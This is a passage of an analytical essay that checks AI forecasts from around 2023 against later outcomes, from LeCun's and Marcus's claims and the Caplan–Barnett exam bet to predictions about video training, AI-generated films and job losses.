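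Brian Chau, one of the sceptics she added, did make a claim about the near future. He wrote that AI progress was "slowing down or close to slowing down" and that economic forecasts should assume abilities close to what AI could do at the time. This was wrong by July 2025 at the latest, when Gemini's Olympiad result far exceeded anything GPT-4 could do in 2023.

The best-known sceptical text of the year is *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, which the linguists Noam Chomsky and Ian Roberts and the AI researcher Jeffrey Watumull published in the New York Times on 8 March 2023, six days before GPT-4 came out. Its most concrete claim is that a program like ChatGPT may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anybody, by analogy with "John ate", which means that he ate something. Readers typed the sentence into ChatGPT and got the ordinary reading, that nobody can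 reason with John. The claim is not strictly false, because it was qualified with "may well", but the example failed as an illustration.

They also claimed that these programs learn real languages no more easily than languages humans could never learn. If so, we could learn little about human language from the programs. Julie Kallini and colleagues tested this in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) by training small models on English and on scrambled versions of it, some with shuffled words and others with rules that depended on counting words. The models learned English more easily. This makes the claim less certain, but I would not call it refuted, because other linguists dispute how far the result extends to other languages and kinds of scrambling.

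The essay's central claim is that language models can describe and predict but can't explain, and that explanation is the mark of true intelligence. ChatGPT will explain why an apple falls, but the authors could answer that it is repeating its training text, and they could say the same about a better explanation next year. They named no output that would change their minds, so this claim can't be scored. Their complaint that the programs produced truths and falsehoods alike fairly described ChatGPT at the time.

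LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, offered something closer to a proof. At a debate at New York University in March 2023 he argued that autoregressive models, which write an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, were doomed. Let $e$ be the chance that any one token takes the answer off course. Then an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

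With an error rate of one in a thousand tokens, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but it rests on a weak assumption that every error is independent of the others and ruins the answer. A reasoning model can notice a mistake halfway through a calculation and go back, as a person can. Such models write thousands of tokens of working before they answer, and this improves their results on hard problems, whereas the formula implies that it should make them worse.

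LeCun also predicted that within five years nobody in their right mind would use autoregressive models. The prediction does not come due until March 2028, but it looks unlikely to come true because the best-known chatbots are still autoregressive. He might yet be right that human-level AI will need some other design, but that is a separate claim with no date.

Gary Marcus did better with seven predictions about GPT-4, published in late December 2022 under the title *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He expected silly errors that were hard to foresee, unreliable reasoning, and frequent confident falsehoods. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 largely confirmed these predictions. He also correctly predicted that alignment would remain unsolved, a question Pressman got wrong. He was partly right to doubt that other programs could rely on GPT-4's output, since developers soon built products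 on it but had to guard against its mistakes.

Most of these forecasts amount to predicting that GPT-3.5's faults would remain in its successor a few months later. That was fairly likely to be right, though many enthusiasts at the time would have disagreed. Marcus's last prediction, that language models might be only part of the route to AGI, cannot be scored. His August 2023 essay, in which he asked what would happen if generative AI turned out to be a dud, cannot be scored either. If he had stated outright that customers would not pay for it, he would have been wrong.

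Conditions can also keep a forecast from being proved wrong. A commenter under Taylor's list gave a 65% chance that no AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad after training on only about as many problems as a human contestant sees, unless someone made a breakthrough bigger than the transformer (the network design behind today's language models). AI systems reached the gold standard in 2025, but they had trained on vastly more text than any student could read, so the forecast has not been proved wrong. It is a reasonable claim about how efficiently machines learn, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a prediction of how soon they would be good at mathematics.

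The sceptical roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept a public scorecard of his own dated predictions since 2018, marking his errors red where he was too pessimistic and blue where he was too optimistic. *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01* (Brooks, 2023) also tracked what others had promised about self-driving cars. None of the promises already due had come true, even late, and he expected those for 2024 and 2025 to fail as well. Waymo's later growth doesn't settle whether he was right, because his list covered particular companies and the dates they had given.

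### The bet on Bryan Caplan's exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his labour economics midterm in January 2023 after a colleague, Alex Tabarrok, assured him that AI could already beat most of their students. It scored 31 out of 100, a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan (2023) reasoned from base rates, estimating that at least 95% of new technologies promise far too much and deliver far too little. He said the enthusiasm looked "more like a mass hysteria than a sensible reaction".

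Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, drew the opposite conclusion from the same D. He explained in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that the best language models of ten years earlier usually could not give a coherent answer to an economics question, and he was extrapolating from that trend. He offered a bet, and Caplan, who had won 24 public bets in a row, accepted.

By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice. The AI gets one attempt at each, Caplan marks the answers as he would a student's, and Barnett wins $500 if it earns an A or A− on at least five. Otherwise, Caplan keeps the $500 that Barnett paid him in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking was unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, who can replace the exam with an older one. If more than four exams are replaced,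 the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his money back.

GPT-4 came out two months later and scored 73 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, which was an A and would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me" and that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029.

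Caplan first suspected that the training data included his blog post, which contained the answers. Friends who knew the field told him it did not, but he ran a better check by giving GPT-4 an exam from a course he had never taught before. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that it scored 74 out of 90, the top mark.

A single exam is still a noisy measurement. Barnett had given GPT-4 the first exam himself and scored it 66. One question asked whether failures in the student loan market should make a selfish person more eager to stay in education. GPT-4 correctly answered "true" in Barnett's run but "false" in Caplan's. Caplan, who stood to lose money if GPT-4 did well, gave it a higher overall score than Barnett did, although they were marking different answers.

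The type of question mattered even more. Caplan gave GPT-4 full marks for knowing what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had argued, but only three out of ten for working out what happens to mechanics' wages when licensing restricts their numbers. In April 2023 a University of Rochester professor gave GPT-4 nine questions from the final exams of his second-year course, and it scored 4 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics*. Barnett's side of the bet looked strong by then, even though GPT-4 had not shown that it could do undergraduate economics.

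The bet did not end there. Caplan declined to concede, on the grounds that he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck, and the deadline is more than two years away. His figure makes sense. If an AI has probability $q$ of an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, it gets at least five out of six with probability

$$q^6 + 6q^5(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.9$ this is 89%, leaving Caplan with 11%. An undated copy of the Manifold prediction market page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* put his chances at 7%.

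Barnett was on the losing side of another bet, the main subject of that page, in which he and Tamay Besiroglu had backed slow progress. In a comment there, someone who appears to be Barnett admits that his timelines were too long and that simply extending past trends would have shown they should expect to lose "unless progress slows down by a lot".

### What a wager adds

Without the bet, no exam result would have shown Caplan's remark about mass hysteria to be wrong. The two men had to agree on a task, a pass mark, a date and a referee, which are resolution criteria that most public claims lack. The risk of losing money also discourages people from saying things they don't believe, though $500 is not much to a professor. A reader commenting on Econlib's *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* (2021) notes that regular bets would also give pundits a track record.

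Another reader there objects that a bet is yes-or-no, while most beliefs about the future are spread over many possibilities. At equal stakes, accepting shows only that each side thought it would probably win, so the bet would have looked the same whether Caplan gave an AI a 5% or a 45% chance of passing. People could learn more about his beliefs from his explanations than from the wager. The bet was also narrower than Caplan's doubts, which were about whether AI would live up to its promises. As commenters pointed out, passing exams is not much use to an employer.

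Long winning streaks also call for some caution, because people choose which bets to accept. Someone who mostly bets against dramatic claims will usually win until one comes true. One of Caplan's readers raised this objection to his base rates before GPT-4 came out. Always predicting "no" would be right at least 95% of the time, but it would miss every transformative technology until it was obvious to everybody.

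The doom half of a forecast like Chen's can be turned into a bet if the optimist pays first, as Caplan explains in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Caplan gave Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world has not ended by 1 January 2030. This lets Colburn spend the money before the world ends, if it does. If a dollar now is worth the same to him as a dollar in 2030, the bet is worth taking only if he thinks doom is more likely than not. If he prefers to have the money sooner, a lower probability is enough. The "god as a servant" half of Chen's claim would be much harder to bet on, since the two sides would first have to agree on what counts as a god.

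### A list that its publisher grades

The State of AI Report made ten predictions in October 2023. Each appears below with its published grade and a stricter verdict based only on the prediction's wording and the reason given for the grade.

| Prediction for the year from October 2023 | Published grade | Stricter verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A Hollywood-grade production uses generative AI for visual effects | Hit | Right |
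| US or UK regulators investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit | Right |
| Global AI governance gets little further than voluntary commitments | Hit | Right |
| An AI-generated song enters the Billboard Hot 100 top 10 or Spotify's Top Hits 2024 | Hit | Wrong |
| A large AI company acquires or builds a company making chips for running models | Hit | Wrong |
| At least one major AI-focused company lists on the stock market | Partial | Partly right |
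| Regulators or others investigate an AI media company over misuse in the US election | Partial | Wrong |
| Self-improving agents far outdo earlier systems in a complex environment | Miss | Wrong |
| A group spends over $1 billion training one model | Miss | Wrong |
| Financial institutions launch debt funds for AI chips | Miss | Wrong, perhaps harshly |

The song prediction is the clearest example of generous grading. It was scored a hit on the grounds that "Heart on My Sleeve", an imitation of the singers Drake and The Weeknd, "already did this", and that another AI song reached number 27 in Germany. But "Heart on My Sleeve" came out in April 2023, before the prediction, and never entered the Hot 100. A German chart position doesn't meet the conditions either.

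The reason given for the grade on the chip company prediction is that Sam Altman was reportedly raising huge sums and large cloud companies were building their own chips, which some had been doing for years. According to the scorecard, the 2024 edition also broadened the wording to "acquires or builds", although State of AI Report promises elsewhere never to edit a prediction after publication. It explained the "partial" for the election prediction with "Not yet, but there's still time", which describes a miss under its own rules.

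One forecast may have been scored too harshly as a miss. In May 2024 the cloud company CoreWeave borrowed $7.5 billion from lenders led by Blackstone, with AI chips as collateral. The loan is close to what the forecaster had in mind, though it is not quite a debt fund.

Under the stricter verdicts, three of the ten predictions were right, one was partly right and six were wrong. That is 30%, or 35% with half credit, compared with the published 50% and 60%. The list may once have had an eleventh prediction. Perrigo (2023), in *How the AI Landscape Has Shifted Over the Past Year*, included one that the European Union's AI Act would fail to become a widely adopted model for regulation, which the scorecard omits. His article went online the day before the report was published, so the editors may have dropped the prediction at the last minute.

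The best of the ten predictions was probably the one about Microsoft and OpenAI, because it named the regulators and the deal. State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* (2026) records that Britain's competition authority began examining the partnership in December 2023, two months after the prediction. The governance forecast was also correct, but predicting that governments will not agree on something within a year is much easier.

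Over all its editions since 2018, the State of AI Report has graded 69 predictions as 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partials get half credit. Marking the 2023 predictions about the song and the chip company as misses would lower the first figure only to 45%, but at least one earlier prediction was also graded leniently. A 2021 prediction that a small image-recognition model would match the best one with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) counts as a hit, although the model was slightly less accurate and had about a fifth of the parameters.

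The publisher grades its own predictions and invites readers to dispute the grades, which they can do only because it prints a reason for each one. In its analysis of the editions up to 2024, it did best on companies and their products, at 75% with half credit for partly correct predictions, and worst on investment and geopolitics, at 38% each. The 2023 list departs from that pattern only in research, where both predictions missed because they expected too much too soon.

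## Predictions about training on video and making video

In 2023, some people predicted that AI companies would run short of text and that training on video would bring the next leap in AI, including an understanding of how the physical world works. Others predicted that AI would soon make convincing video, and then whole films. Either prediction could have come true without the other, because a chatbot can learn from YouTube videos without being able to make video, and a program that makes good video may not help make chatbots more intelligent.

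### The expected shortage of text

Developers' demand for training text was growing much faster than the supply of human writing. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Epoch AI, estimated that high-quality text, such as books and news articles, would probably run out before 2026. The 2024 revision covered all public text written by people and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate.

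The revised date comes from a short calculation. The web pages that search engines index hold about 510 trillion tokens. Much of this is too poor to use, but developers can train on the better parts several times, so the paper puts the effective stock at about 400 trillion. The largest training sets of 2024 had roughly 10 trillion tokens, and such sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Since

$$10 \times 2.4^{4.2} \approx 400,$$

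the stock would last a little over four years.

The original forecast was partly right. The New York Times reported in April 2024, in an investigation republished by the NZ Herald, that OpenAI had used up every source of reputable English text on the internet and needed more for its next model, so at least one company ran short early. But developers then learned that carefully filtered web pages could train models as well as curated collections did, which meant that more text counted as high-quality than had been assumed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2023 that there was a 10% chance that a lack of data would stall progress from scale, and no such stall has happened so far.

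Video looked like an obvious source of more training data. One commenter in the r/singularity thread hoped that 2023 would bring "breakthroughs in data" and listed synthetic data (training material that models write themselves), transfer learning and "opening up video content" as possible sources. The comment earned 47 points. By mid-2023 the idea had reached the business press. Victor's *Why YouTube Could Give Google an Edge in AI* discussed the advantage Google might get from owning the site.

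Villalobos and colleagues conclude that images and video cannot prevent a shortage of training data. They estimate that all the video on the web is worth about 1,350 trillion tokens, and all the images another 300 trillion. Adding both to the indexed text would multiply the stock by 4.2. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay a shortage by about 20 months, and only if a token of video is as useful for training as a token of text.

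### LeCun's argument from the senses

Yann LeCun wanted video for a different reason, which would apply even if text were unlimited. At the New York University debate in March 2023, he argued that language models need sensory grounding because nobody writes down most of what we know about the physical world. In January 2022 he had given the example that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. He thought no text explained this and even a "GPT-5000" would not learn it. By the end of that year, ChatGPT could say that the object would move.

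In early 2024 LeCun supported the argument with an estimate. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain roughly 20 megabytes a second, for a total of about $10^{15}$ bytes. That is some 50 times as much as the largest text training sets of the time. But the estimate counts the raw signal, which is mostly repetitive, since a bedroom wall looks much the same from one moment to the next. Children who are blind from birth also learn what happens to a cup when the table moves. Their case shows that the number of bytes the eyes send is a poor guide to what a mind needs, though it doesn't show that text is enough, because these children also have touch.

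### Transcripts, frames and prediction

"Training on video" can mean several things, and forecasters rarely specified which. The method that takes the least computing is to transcribe the speech and discard the pictures. A model trained this way learns what people say in videos, but nothing about how things look or move.

According to a New York Times investigation, OpenAI built a speech recognition program called Whisper and used it to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4. OpenAI's president helped to collect some of the videos. Google also transcribed YouTube videos, and said that its agreements with creators allowed this. OpenAI had no such agreements. Engadget's *OpenAI and Google reportedly used transcriptions of YouTube videos* notes that days before the investigation was published, YouTube's chief executive had said that training OpenAI's video generator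 on the site's videos would break YouTube's rules.

People speak at about 150 words a minute, so a million hours of speech contains only around 9 billion words, or 11 billion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues put the training set of a model like GPT-4 at about 13 trillion tokens, so the transcripts would make up roughly a thousandth of it. They may have helped more than their share suggests, because they record natural conversation, but they can hardly explain why GPT-4 was so much better than GPT-3.5. They also came too early to count as a success for the forum, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before the commenter hoped that someone would open up video.

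A developer can also cut each video into still frames and train the model on these together with text. Google trained Gemini this way. It disclosed in its December 2023 technical report that the training data included images, audio and video as well as text, and that Gemini processes a video as a sequence of frames. Google did not publish the proportions, so outsiders can't tell how much the video contributed to Gemini's performance.

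*Rating my AI predictions* marks as correct, despite Gemini, a 90% forecast that no major laboratory would announce video in a production-ready language model in 2023, but "wrong" is the better verdict. The forecast ruled out papers as well as press releases, and Google DeepMind's technical report on Gemini describes video input and gives test results for it. Google put a version of Gemini into its Bard chatbot the day it published the report. Bard's users couldn't show it a video, which leaves some room to argue about "production-ready".

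The most ambitious method is to hide part of a clip and train a model to predict it. The theory is that a model can't predict where a ball will land without learning something about how balls fall. Video generators predict the pixels themselves. LeCun objects that this wastes effort on details nobody could predict, such as the position of every leaf on a tree.

His alternative is the basis of V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta that Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained on over a million hours of internet video. One network, the encoder $E$, turns the visible part of a clip, $x$, into a list of numbers that describes it. Another network, the predictor $P$, has to guess the description of the hidden part, $y$. Training reduces the gap

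$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1$$

where $\bar{E}$ is a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The slow copy helps prevent the networks from cheating by giving every clip the same description. A survey of the field, *World Models* (2026), calls this a shift from "generative" to "predictive" learning.

Assran and colleagues then added less than 62 hours of robot video, so that the model could also predict the results of a robot arm's movements. To choose a movement, the model predicts the results of many candidates and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to a photograph of the goal. In two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. An earlier robot model, Octo, succeeded in 15% and 10% of attempts.

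The researchers also adapted Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of video, to control the arm in one of the laboratories. It never completed the pick-and-place task and needed four minutes to plan each movement, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2. This is good evidence for LeCun's view that a robot shouldn't plan by generating images, but weaker evidence that video teaches a model physics in general. The researchers based each success rate on ten attempts per laboratory, tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked, and had to supply photographs of the intermediate steps.

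Video models did worse on tests of physical understanding. Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 simple events for *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), gave video generators the opening of each, and compared the generated continuations with what really happened. On a scale where 100 means as close as two real recordings of the same event, no generator reached a third of that score. OpenAI's Sora made the clips that were hardest to tell from real ones but did badly on physics, so realistic video was not proof of physical understanding. Meta released its own test with V-JEPA 2, in which models have to notice impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen. Most models did little better than guessing, while people were nearly always right. These results are from 2025, and newer systems may well do better.

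### Where the next leap came from

The biggest gains after GPT-4 came in mathematics and programming, and a fairly clean experiment suggests they came from rewarding models for correct answers, without any training on video. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had taken a model trained only on text, given it problems with checkable answers, and rewarded it when it was right. The model's score on a hard American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71% as it learned to reason at greater length before answering.

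Villalobos and colleagues partly anticipated this. In their 2024 revision, they called model-made data one of the most promising ways around the shortage and noted that it worked best where answers were easy to verify, as in mathematics, programming and games. The forum commenter's list of data sources also looks better because it included synthetic data, but it named several possibilities, which made the prediction hard to get wrong.

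The forecast that video would bring the next leap was therefore wrong for language models. It is hard to say how wrong, because the companies don't publish results for models trained without video. Video may, for example, have helped models read charts and screens. For robots, the forecast may just have been too early.

### The forum's hopes for generated video

When r/singularity members posted their predictions in November 2022, Google and Meta had shown the first decent video clips made from written descriptions, but the public could not use either company's tool. The thread contains at least seven claims about what would follow in 2023.

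| Claim for 2023 | Points | Outcome | Verdict | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big improvements in making video from text | 56 | Runway opened its Gen-2 tool to the public in June 2023 | Right | 0 |
| Generated video gets as far as images had by summer 2022 | 47 | Short, unsteady clips at the end of 2023 | Partly right | +0.1 to +0.9 |
| People create a film or video game by describing it | 10 | No such tool that year | Wrong | Over +1 |
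| Generated video is "really damn good" by December | 8 | Impressive to some | Cannot be scored | Does not apply |
| Video "perfected" | 7 | Faces and limbs still melted | Wrong | No agreed date |
| AI animation appears in TikTok and Instagram videos | 3 | It did | Right | 0 |
| A simple game generates itself as people play | 2 | Decart released one in October 2024 | Wrong | +0.8 |

The range for the second claim depends on what counts as fulfilling it. OpenAI showed Sora in February 2024, six weeks after the deadline. It could make clips of up to a minute in which people and objects mostly kept their shape. OpenAI didn't release it to the public until that December, whereas many people were already using image generators by the summer of 2022.

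The most perceptive comment on the subject got one point. Its poster hoped that generated video would become much more stable from one moment to the next, but thought this might be too hard to achieve in a year. The tools of 2023 lacked that stability, and it was what made Sora startling. Another user quickly corrected the person who predicted "perfected" video, pointing out that the technology had only just entered its infancy.

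### Joe Russo's two years

In April 2023 Joe Russo, who co-directed *Avengers: Endgame*, described a future in which a viewer asks a streaming service for a romantic comedy starring lifelike copies of themselves and Marilyn Monroe, and AI produces a "very competent story" 90 minutes long. When asked how many years it would be before AI could create a movie, he answered only "Two years?" (Porzio, 2023, *Avengers*).

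Coverage soon dropped the question mark. The A.V. Club ran a headline in which *Avengers* director Russo "expects a fully AI movie within two years", and most later discussion treats this as the prediction. Russo was not a neutral observer, since he sat on the boards of several AI companies.

His deadline was April 2025, and the verdict depends on what it means for AI to "create a movie".

| Meaning | First known example | Error in years |
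|---|---|---|
| People use AI to generate the pictures for a feature-length film | *Our T2 Remake*, a parody by 50 artists, March 2024 | −1.1 |
| Such a film gets a nationwide cinema release | *Sanxingdui*, China, October 2026 | +1.5 |
| AI makes a good 90-minute film on request | None | Over +1.6 |

Russo had just described a film made on request, so the last meaning is the most natural, and on that reading he was wrong. Both journalists who checked largely agreed. Johnston wrote in *The MCU Could Soon Start To Dabble In AI*, at the two-year mark, that "we're not quite at that point". A year later, Landymore was harsher in *Three Years Ago Today, “Avengers” Director Joe Russo Predicted*, adding that AI was nowhere near good enough to generate entire movies. Within eight months, Chinese and American cinemas were showing films whose pictures were all AI-generated, although people had put a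 great deal of work into them.

A forecast from a film executive came closer. In a January 2024 speech that Fordham University reported, the investor Josh Wolfe said he had asked the head of a major movie company for the craziest thing he could imagine happening within two to three years. The executive described a full cinematic feature with no actors, cinematography, lighting or set design. The films of late 2026 arrived within that period and had no sets or cameras, but people still did the jobs on his list, so "partly right" seems fair.

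### The films of late 2026

The tools improved in steps after Sora. In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generates video with speech and sound effects, though only a few seconds at a time. By early 2026 well-known film-makers were using such tools for short work. Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026) describes a series from Aronofsky's studio with lifelike versions of George Washington and Benjamin Franklin.

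*Sanxingdui*, a fantasy about an ancient Chinese civilisation, opened on 23 October 2026. It cost just over 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million, according to *China’s first fully AI-generated feature film to hit cinemas on Friday* (Chen, 2026). Russo's own film *The Electric State* cost $320 million, more than 200 times as much, according to Landymore.

The film took more human work than the label "fully AI-generated" suggests. The team spent over two years on it, making more than a hundred versions of the whole film and generating 1.2 million preliminary images, or about 200 for each second of its roughly 100 minutes. They divided the work into 17 professional functions, including cinematography and lighting. Reviewers checked the film frame by frame because pictures that looked fine on a phone often didn't on a cinema screen.

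Audiences were not eager to see China's first fully AI-generated film. *China Debuts Its First Fully AI-Generated Film* (2026) reported weak advance sales, and gen-ai.news' *China’s First Fully AI-Generated Film is Crashing and Burning* (2026) found that the film was struggling despite 10,000 screenings on its opening day. Poor sales matter for forecasts that AI would replace Hollywood, but they don't count against forecasts about what AI can do.

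The American film *Gods Don't Give Gifts* opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. The headline of CBS News' *First-ever fully AI movie hits theaters* (2026) overlooks *Sanxingdui*, but Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026) cites The Hollywood Reporter's more careful claim that it is apparently the first major fully AI film in US cinemas. Cheng's *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following* (2026) explains that the film's director, Zack London, already had an audience for his AI videos on YouTube. The film is a set of vignettes, so it is less important to keep characters looking the same for an hour and a half.

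AI generated every image in the film, but people supplied the voices and the music. *First major film made with AI imagery opens in cinemas* (2026) reports that the crew numbered about 31 and that London described a year of 60-hour weeks. If all of them worked those hours, the film took more than 90,000 hours of work. The Academy, which awards the Oscars, still excluded it from the animation category, where the rules require human craft.

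### What traders expected

In February 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander asked users of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, whether AI would be able to make a good full-length film from a written request by 2028. His column *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024) reports that the market's estimated probability fell sharply in the months before OpenAI demonstrated its video generator Sora, for reasons Alexander could not explain, then rose from about 30% to about 40% after the demonstration.

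A rise of ten points was a modest response and seems sensible in hindsight. Alexander sketched the "dumbest possible way" to make a film, in which GPT-4 would write a plot, expand it into 100 scenes and pass each to Sora as a one-minute clip. He thought the remaining obstacles, mainly sound and keeping the actors consistent, needed gradual improvement rather than a breakthrough. He was right about sound, which Veo 3 added 15 months later. But the makers of *Sanxingdui* still needed people to choose, reject and redo pictures at every stage, and a system that meets Alexander's conditions would have to do all of that itself.

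The market's deadline has not passed. If such a system appears in time, the 40% probability after Sora will score better than the 30% before it, with a squared error of 0.36 instead of 0.49. If none does, the earlier probability will score better, with 0.09 instead of 0.16.

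## Predictions about job loss, checked against employment records

The most repeated job forecast of 2023, that AI would wipe out 300 million jobs, was usually attributed to the bank Goldman Sachs, but it misstated the bank's estimate. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, published by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues on 26 March 2023, estimated that generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) could "expose the equivalent of 300mn full-time jobs to automation". Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If AI could do a quarter of the work of each of four clerks, the four would add one full-time job to the total, even if they all kept their jobs.

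Within days, the press was describing exposed jobs as jobs that could be lost. *300 Million Jobs on AI Chopping Block?* (2023), from SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, said that 300 million jobs "could be eliminated", though it added that new jobs had historically made up for automated ones. Silicon Republic's *Generative AI could replace 300m jobs, Goldman Sachs predicts* said the jobs "could be lost".

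The report also estimated how many workers AI would replace, but that estimate drew much less attention. The economists assumed "for illustration" that AI would replace workers in jobs where it could do at least half the work, and assist those in jobs where it could do 10–49% of it. On that assumption, AI would replace 7% of American workers (about 11 million people), assist 63% and leave 30% unaffected. The economists expected most of the displaced workers to find other jobs.

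Goldman Sachs's economists gave no date for their estimates of 300 million jobs exposed to automation and a 7% rise in global GDP, so neither can be scored. They expected the ten-year period of gains to begin once about half of businesses had adopted the technology, which had taken roughly 20 years for the electric motor and the personal computer. They were also unsure enough to leave the findings out of the bank's baseline economic forecasts.

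### How an exposure estimate works

Goldman Sachs started from O\*NET, a US government database that describes the work done in about a thousand occupations. The economists judged that AI could help with 13 of the database's 39 general work activities, such as processing information and scheduling. They assumed it could handle tasks up to level 4 on O\*NET's seven-point difficulty scale. Working out the interest cost of financing a new building is a level 4 task, and analysing the cost of medical care at every US hospital is level 6. They also excluded jobs done mostly outdoors or by physical labour.

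This gave an exposure of 25% for all American work, 46% for office support and 6% for construction. Letting AI do level 6 tasks as well raised the total only to 27%, but limiting it to level 2 tasks cut the total to 14%. Including outdoor and physical jobs raised the total from 25% to 35%. The estimate therefore depended heavily on how capable the economists assumed AI would be and which jobs they excluded.

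Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, went through the same database task by task. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. For each task, they asked whether a language model could at least halve the time a worker needed, with no loss of quality. The researchers and a group of OpenAI's experienced annotators gave each task one of three labels, and GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately:

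- E0: no such saving
- E1: a chatbot alone would save that much time
- E2: a chatbot would save that much only with extra software built around it

Three measures of an occupation's exposure follow from the shares of its tasks with each label:

$$\alpha = E1, \qquad \beta = E1 + 0.5 \times E2, \qquad \zeta = E1 + E2$$

The human raters placed interpreters and translators among the most exposed occupations, with an $\alpha$ of 76.5% and a $\beta$ of 82.4%. The difference of 5.9 points is half the share of tasks labelled E2, so about 11.8% of the tasks are exposed only with extra software. That makes $\zeta$ about 88% and leaves about 12% of tasks not exposed. These percentages fit a list of 17 equally weighted tasks, with 13 labelled E1, two labelled E2 and two labelled E0.

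An exposure of 88% does not mean that 88% of translators will lose their jobs. Suppose translators spend equal time on each task, and a chatbot halves the time for the 76.5% of tasks labelled E1. Total hours would fall by 38% if customers ordered the same amount of translation as before, but would stay the same if translation got cheaper and customers ordered 62% more. *GPTs are GPTs* does not estimate how much more they would order, and its exposure measure does not distinguish between helping workers and displacing them.

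The paper's best-known result is that 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of tasks exposed, and 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed. Both figures use $\beta$, and the second depends heavily on that choice. Based on the human ratings, only 3% of workers were in occupations with at least half of tasks exposed to the language models of the time without added software, but the share rose to as much as 49% when every foreseeable tool was included.

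The raters also knew little about many of the jobs. Eloundou and colleagues admit that their method gave barbers a surprisingly high exposure because it ignored how important each task is to the job. They say they make no predictions about when anyone would develop or adopt the technology, so their figures can't be scored as a job-loss forecast. But other researchers later used the ratings to check whether employment fell more in exposed occupations, which is a fair test of whether exposure means anything.

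### Forecasts with a number and a date

In May 2023, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, said the company would suspend or slow hiring in back-office functions such as human resources (Ford, 2023, *IBM’s CEO expects A.I. to be so good at back office work*). These functions employed about 26,000 people, and Krishna said he "could easily see 30% of that getting replaced" over five years. That would be about 7,800 jobs by May 2028, some of which IBM would cut by not replacing people who left. After the interview, a spokesperson told the trade magazine CRN that IBM had no "blanket hiring 'pause' in place" (*IBM Explores AI, Automation To Replace Thousands Of Jobs*).

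By May 2025 IBM, a company of about 270,000 people, had used AI to replace several hundred human resources staff, according to SHRM, while its total employment had risen. IBM also reported that its AskHR program was handling 94% of routine staff enquiries, such as questions about holidays and pay, yet that automation had removed only hundreds of jobs. Even 999 jobs would be only 13% of the number Krishna predicted, with 40% of his five years gone. The full count could be higher, because human resources is only one part of the back office.

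Since then, IBM has announced both layoffs and more hiring. In late 2025 it said it would lay off a "low single-digit percentage" of staff. Fortune (2025) calculated that even 1% would be about 2,700 people, though IBM expected new hiring to keep its US headcount roughly flat. In February 2026 its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said that IBM was tripling its entry-level hiring, including of software developers (Fore, 2026, *IBM is tripling the number of Gen Z entry-level jobs*). Her reason was that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, so IBM had to "rewrite every job" (Axios, 2026, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*).

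Krishna's forecast will be hard to score even in 2028, unless IBM reports how many of the 26,000 roles have gone and why. He also said only that he "could easily see" the losses happening, so he could deny having made a firm prediction.

The World Economic Forum published its *Future of Jobs Report 2023* at almost the same time. Based on a survey of 803 companies, it projected that employers would create 69 million jobs and eliminate 83 million by 2027, a net loss of 14 million, or 2% of the jobs it covered. The companies were taking account of slow growth, high prices and the shift to green energy as well as AI, though news stories often treated the projection as a forecast about AI. Half of the companies expected AI to create jobs, and only a quarter expected it to cut them.

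The Forum's next survey, published in January 2025, projected a net gain of 78 million jobs by 2030. It covers a different period, so it doesn't refute the earlier projection of a net loss. But such a large change in under two years suggests that these surveys mostly reflect how employers feel about the economy at the time.

In mid-2023 Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, said that there would be no programmers in five years. That July he also told investors that most of India's outsourced coding jobs would be gone within a year or two. In July 2025 India's technology industry still employed more than five million people. Its largest company, Tata Consultancy Services, announced about 12,000 job cuts that month, or 2% of its staff.

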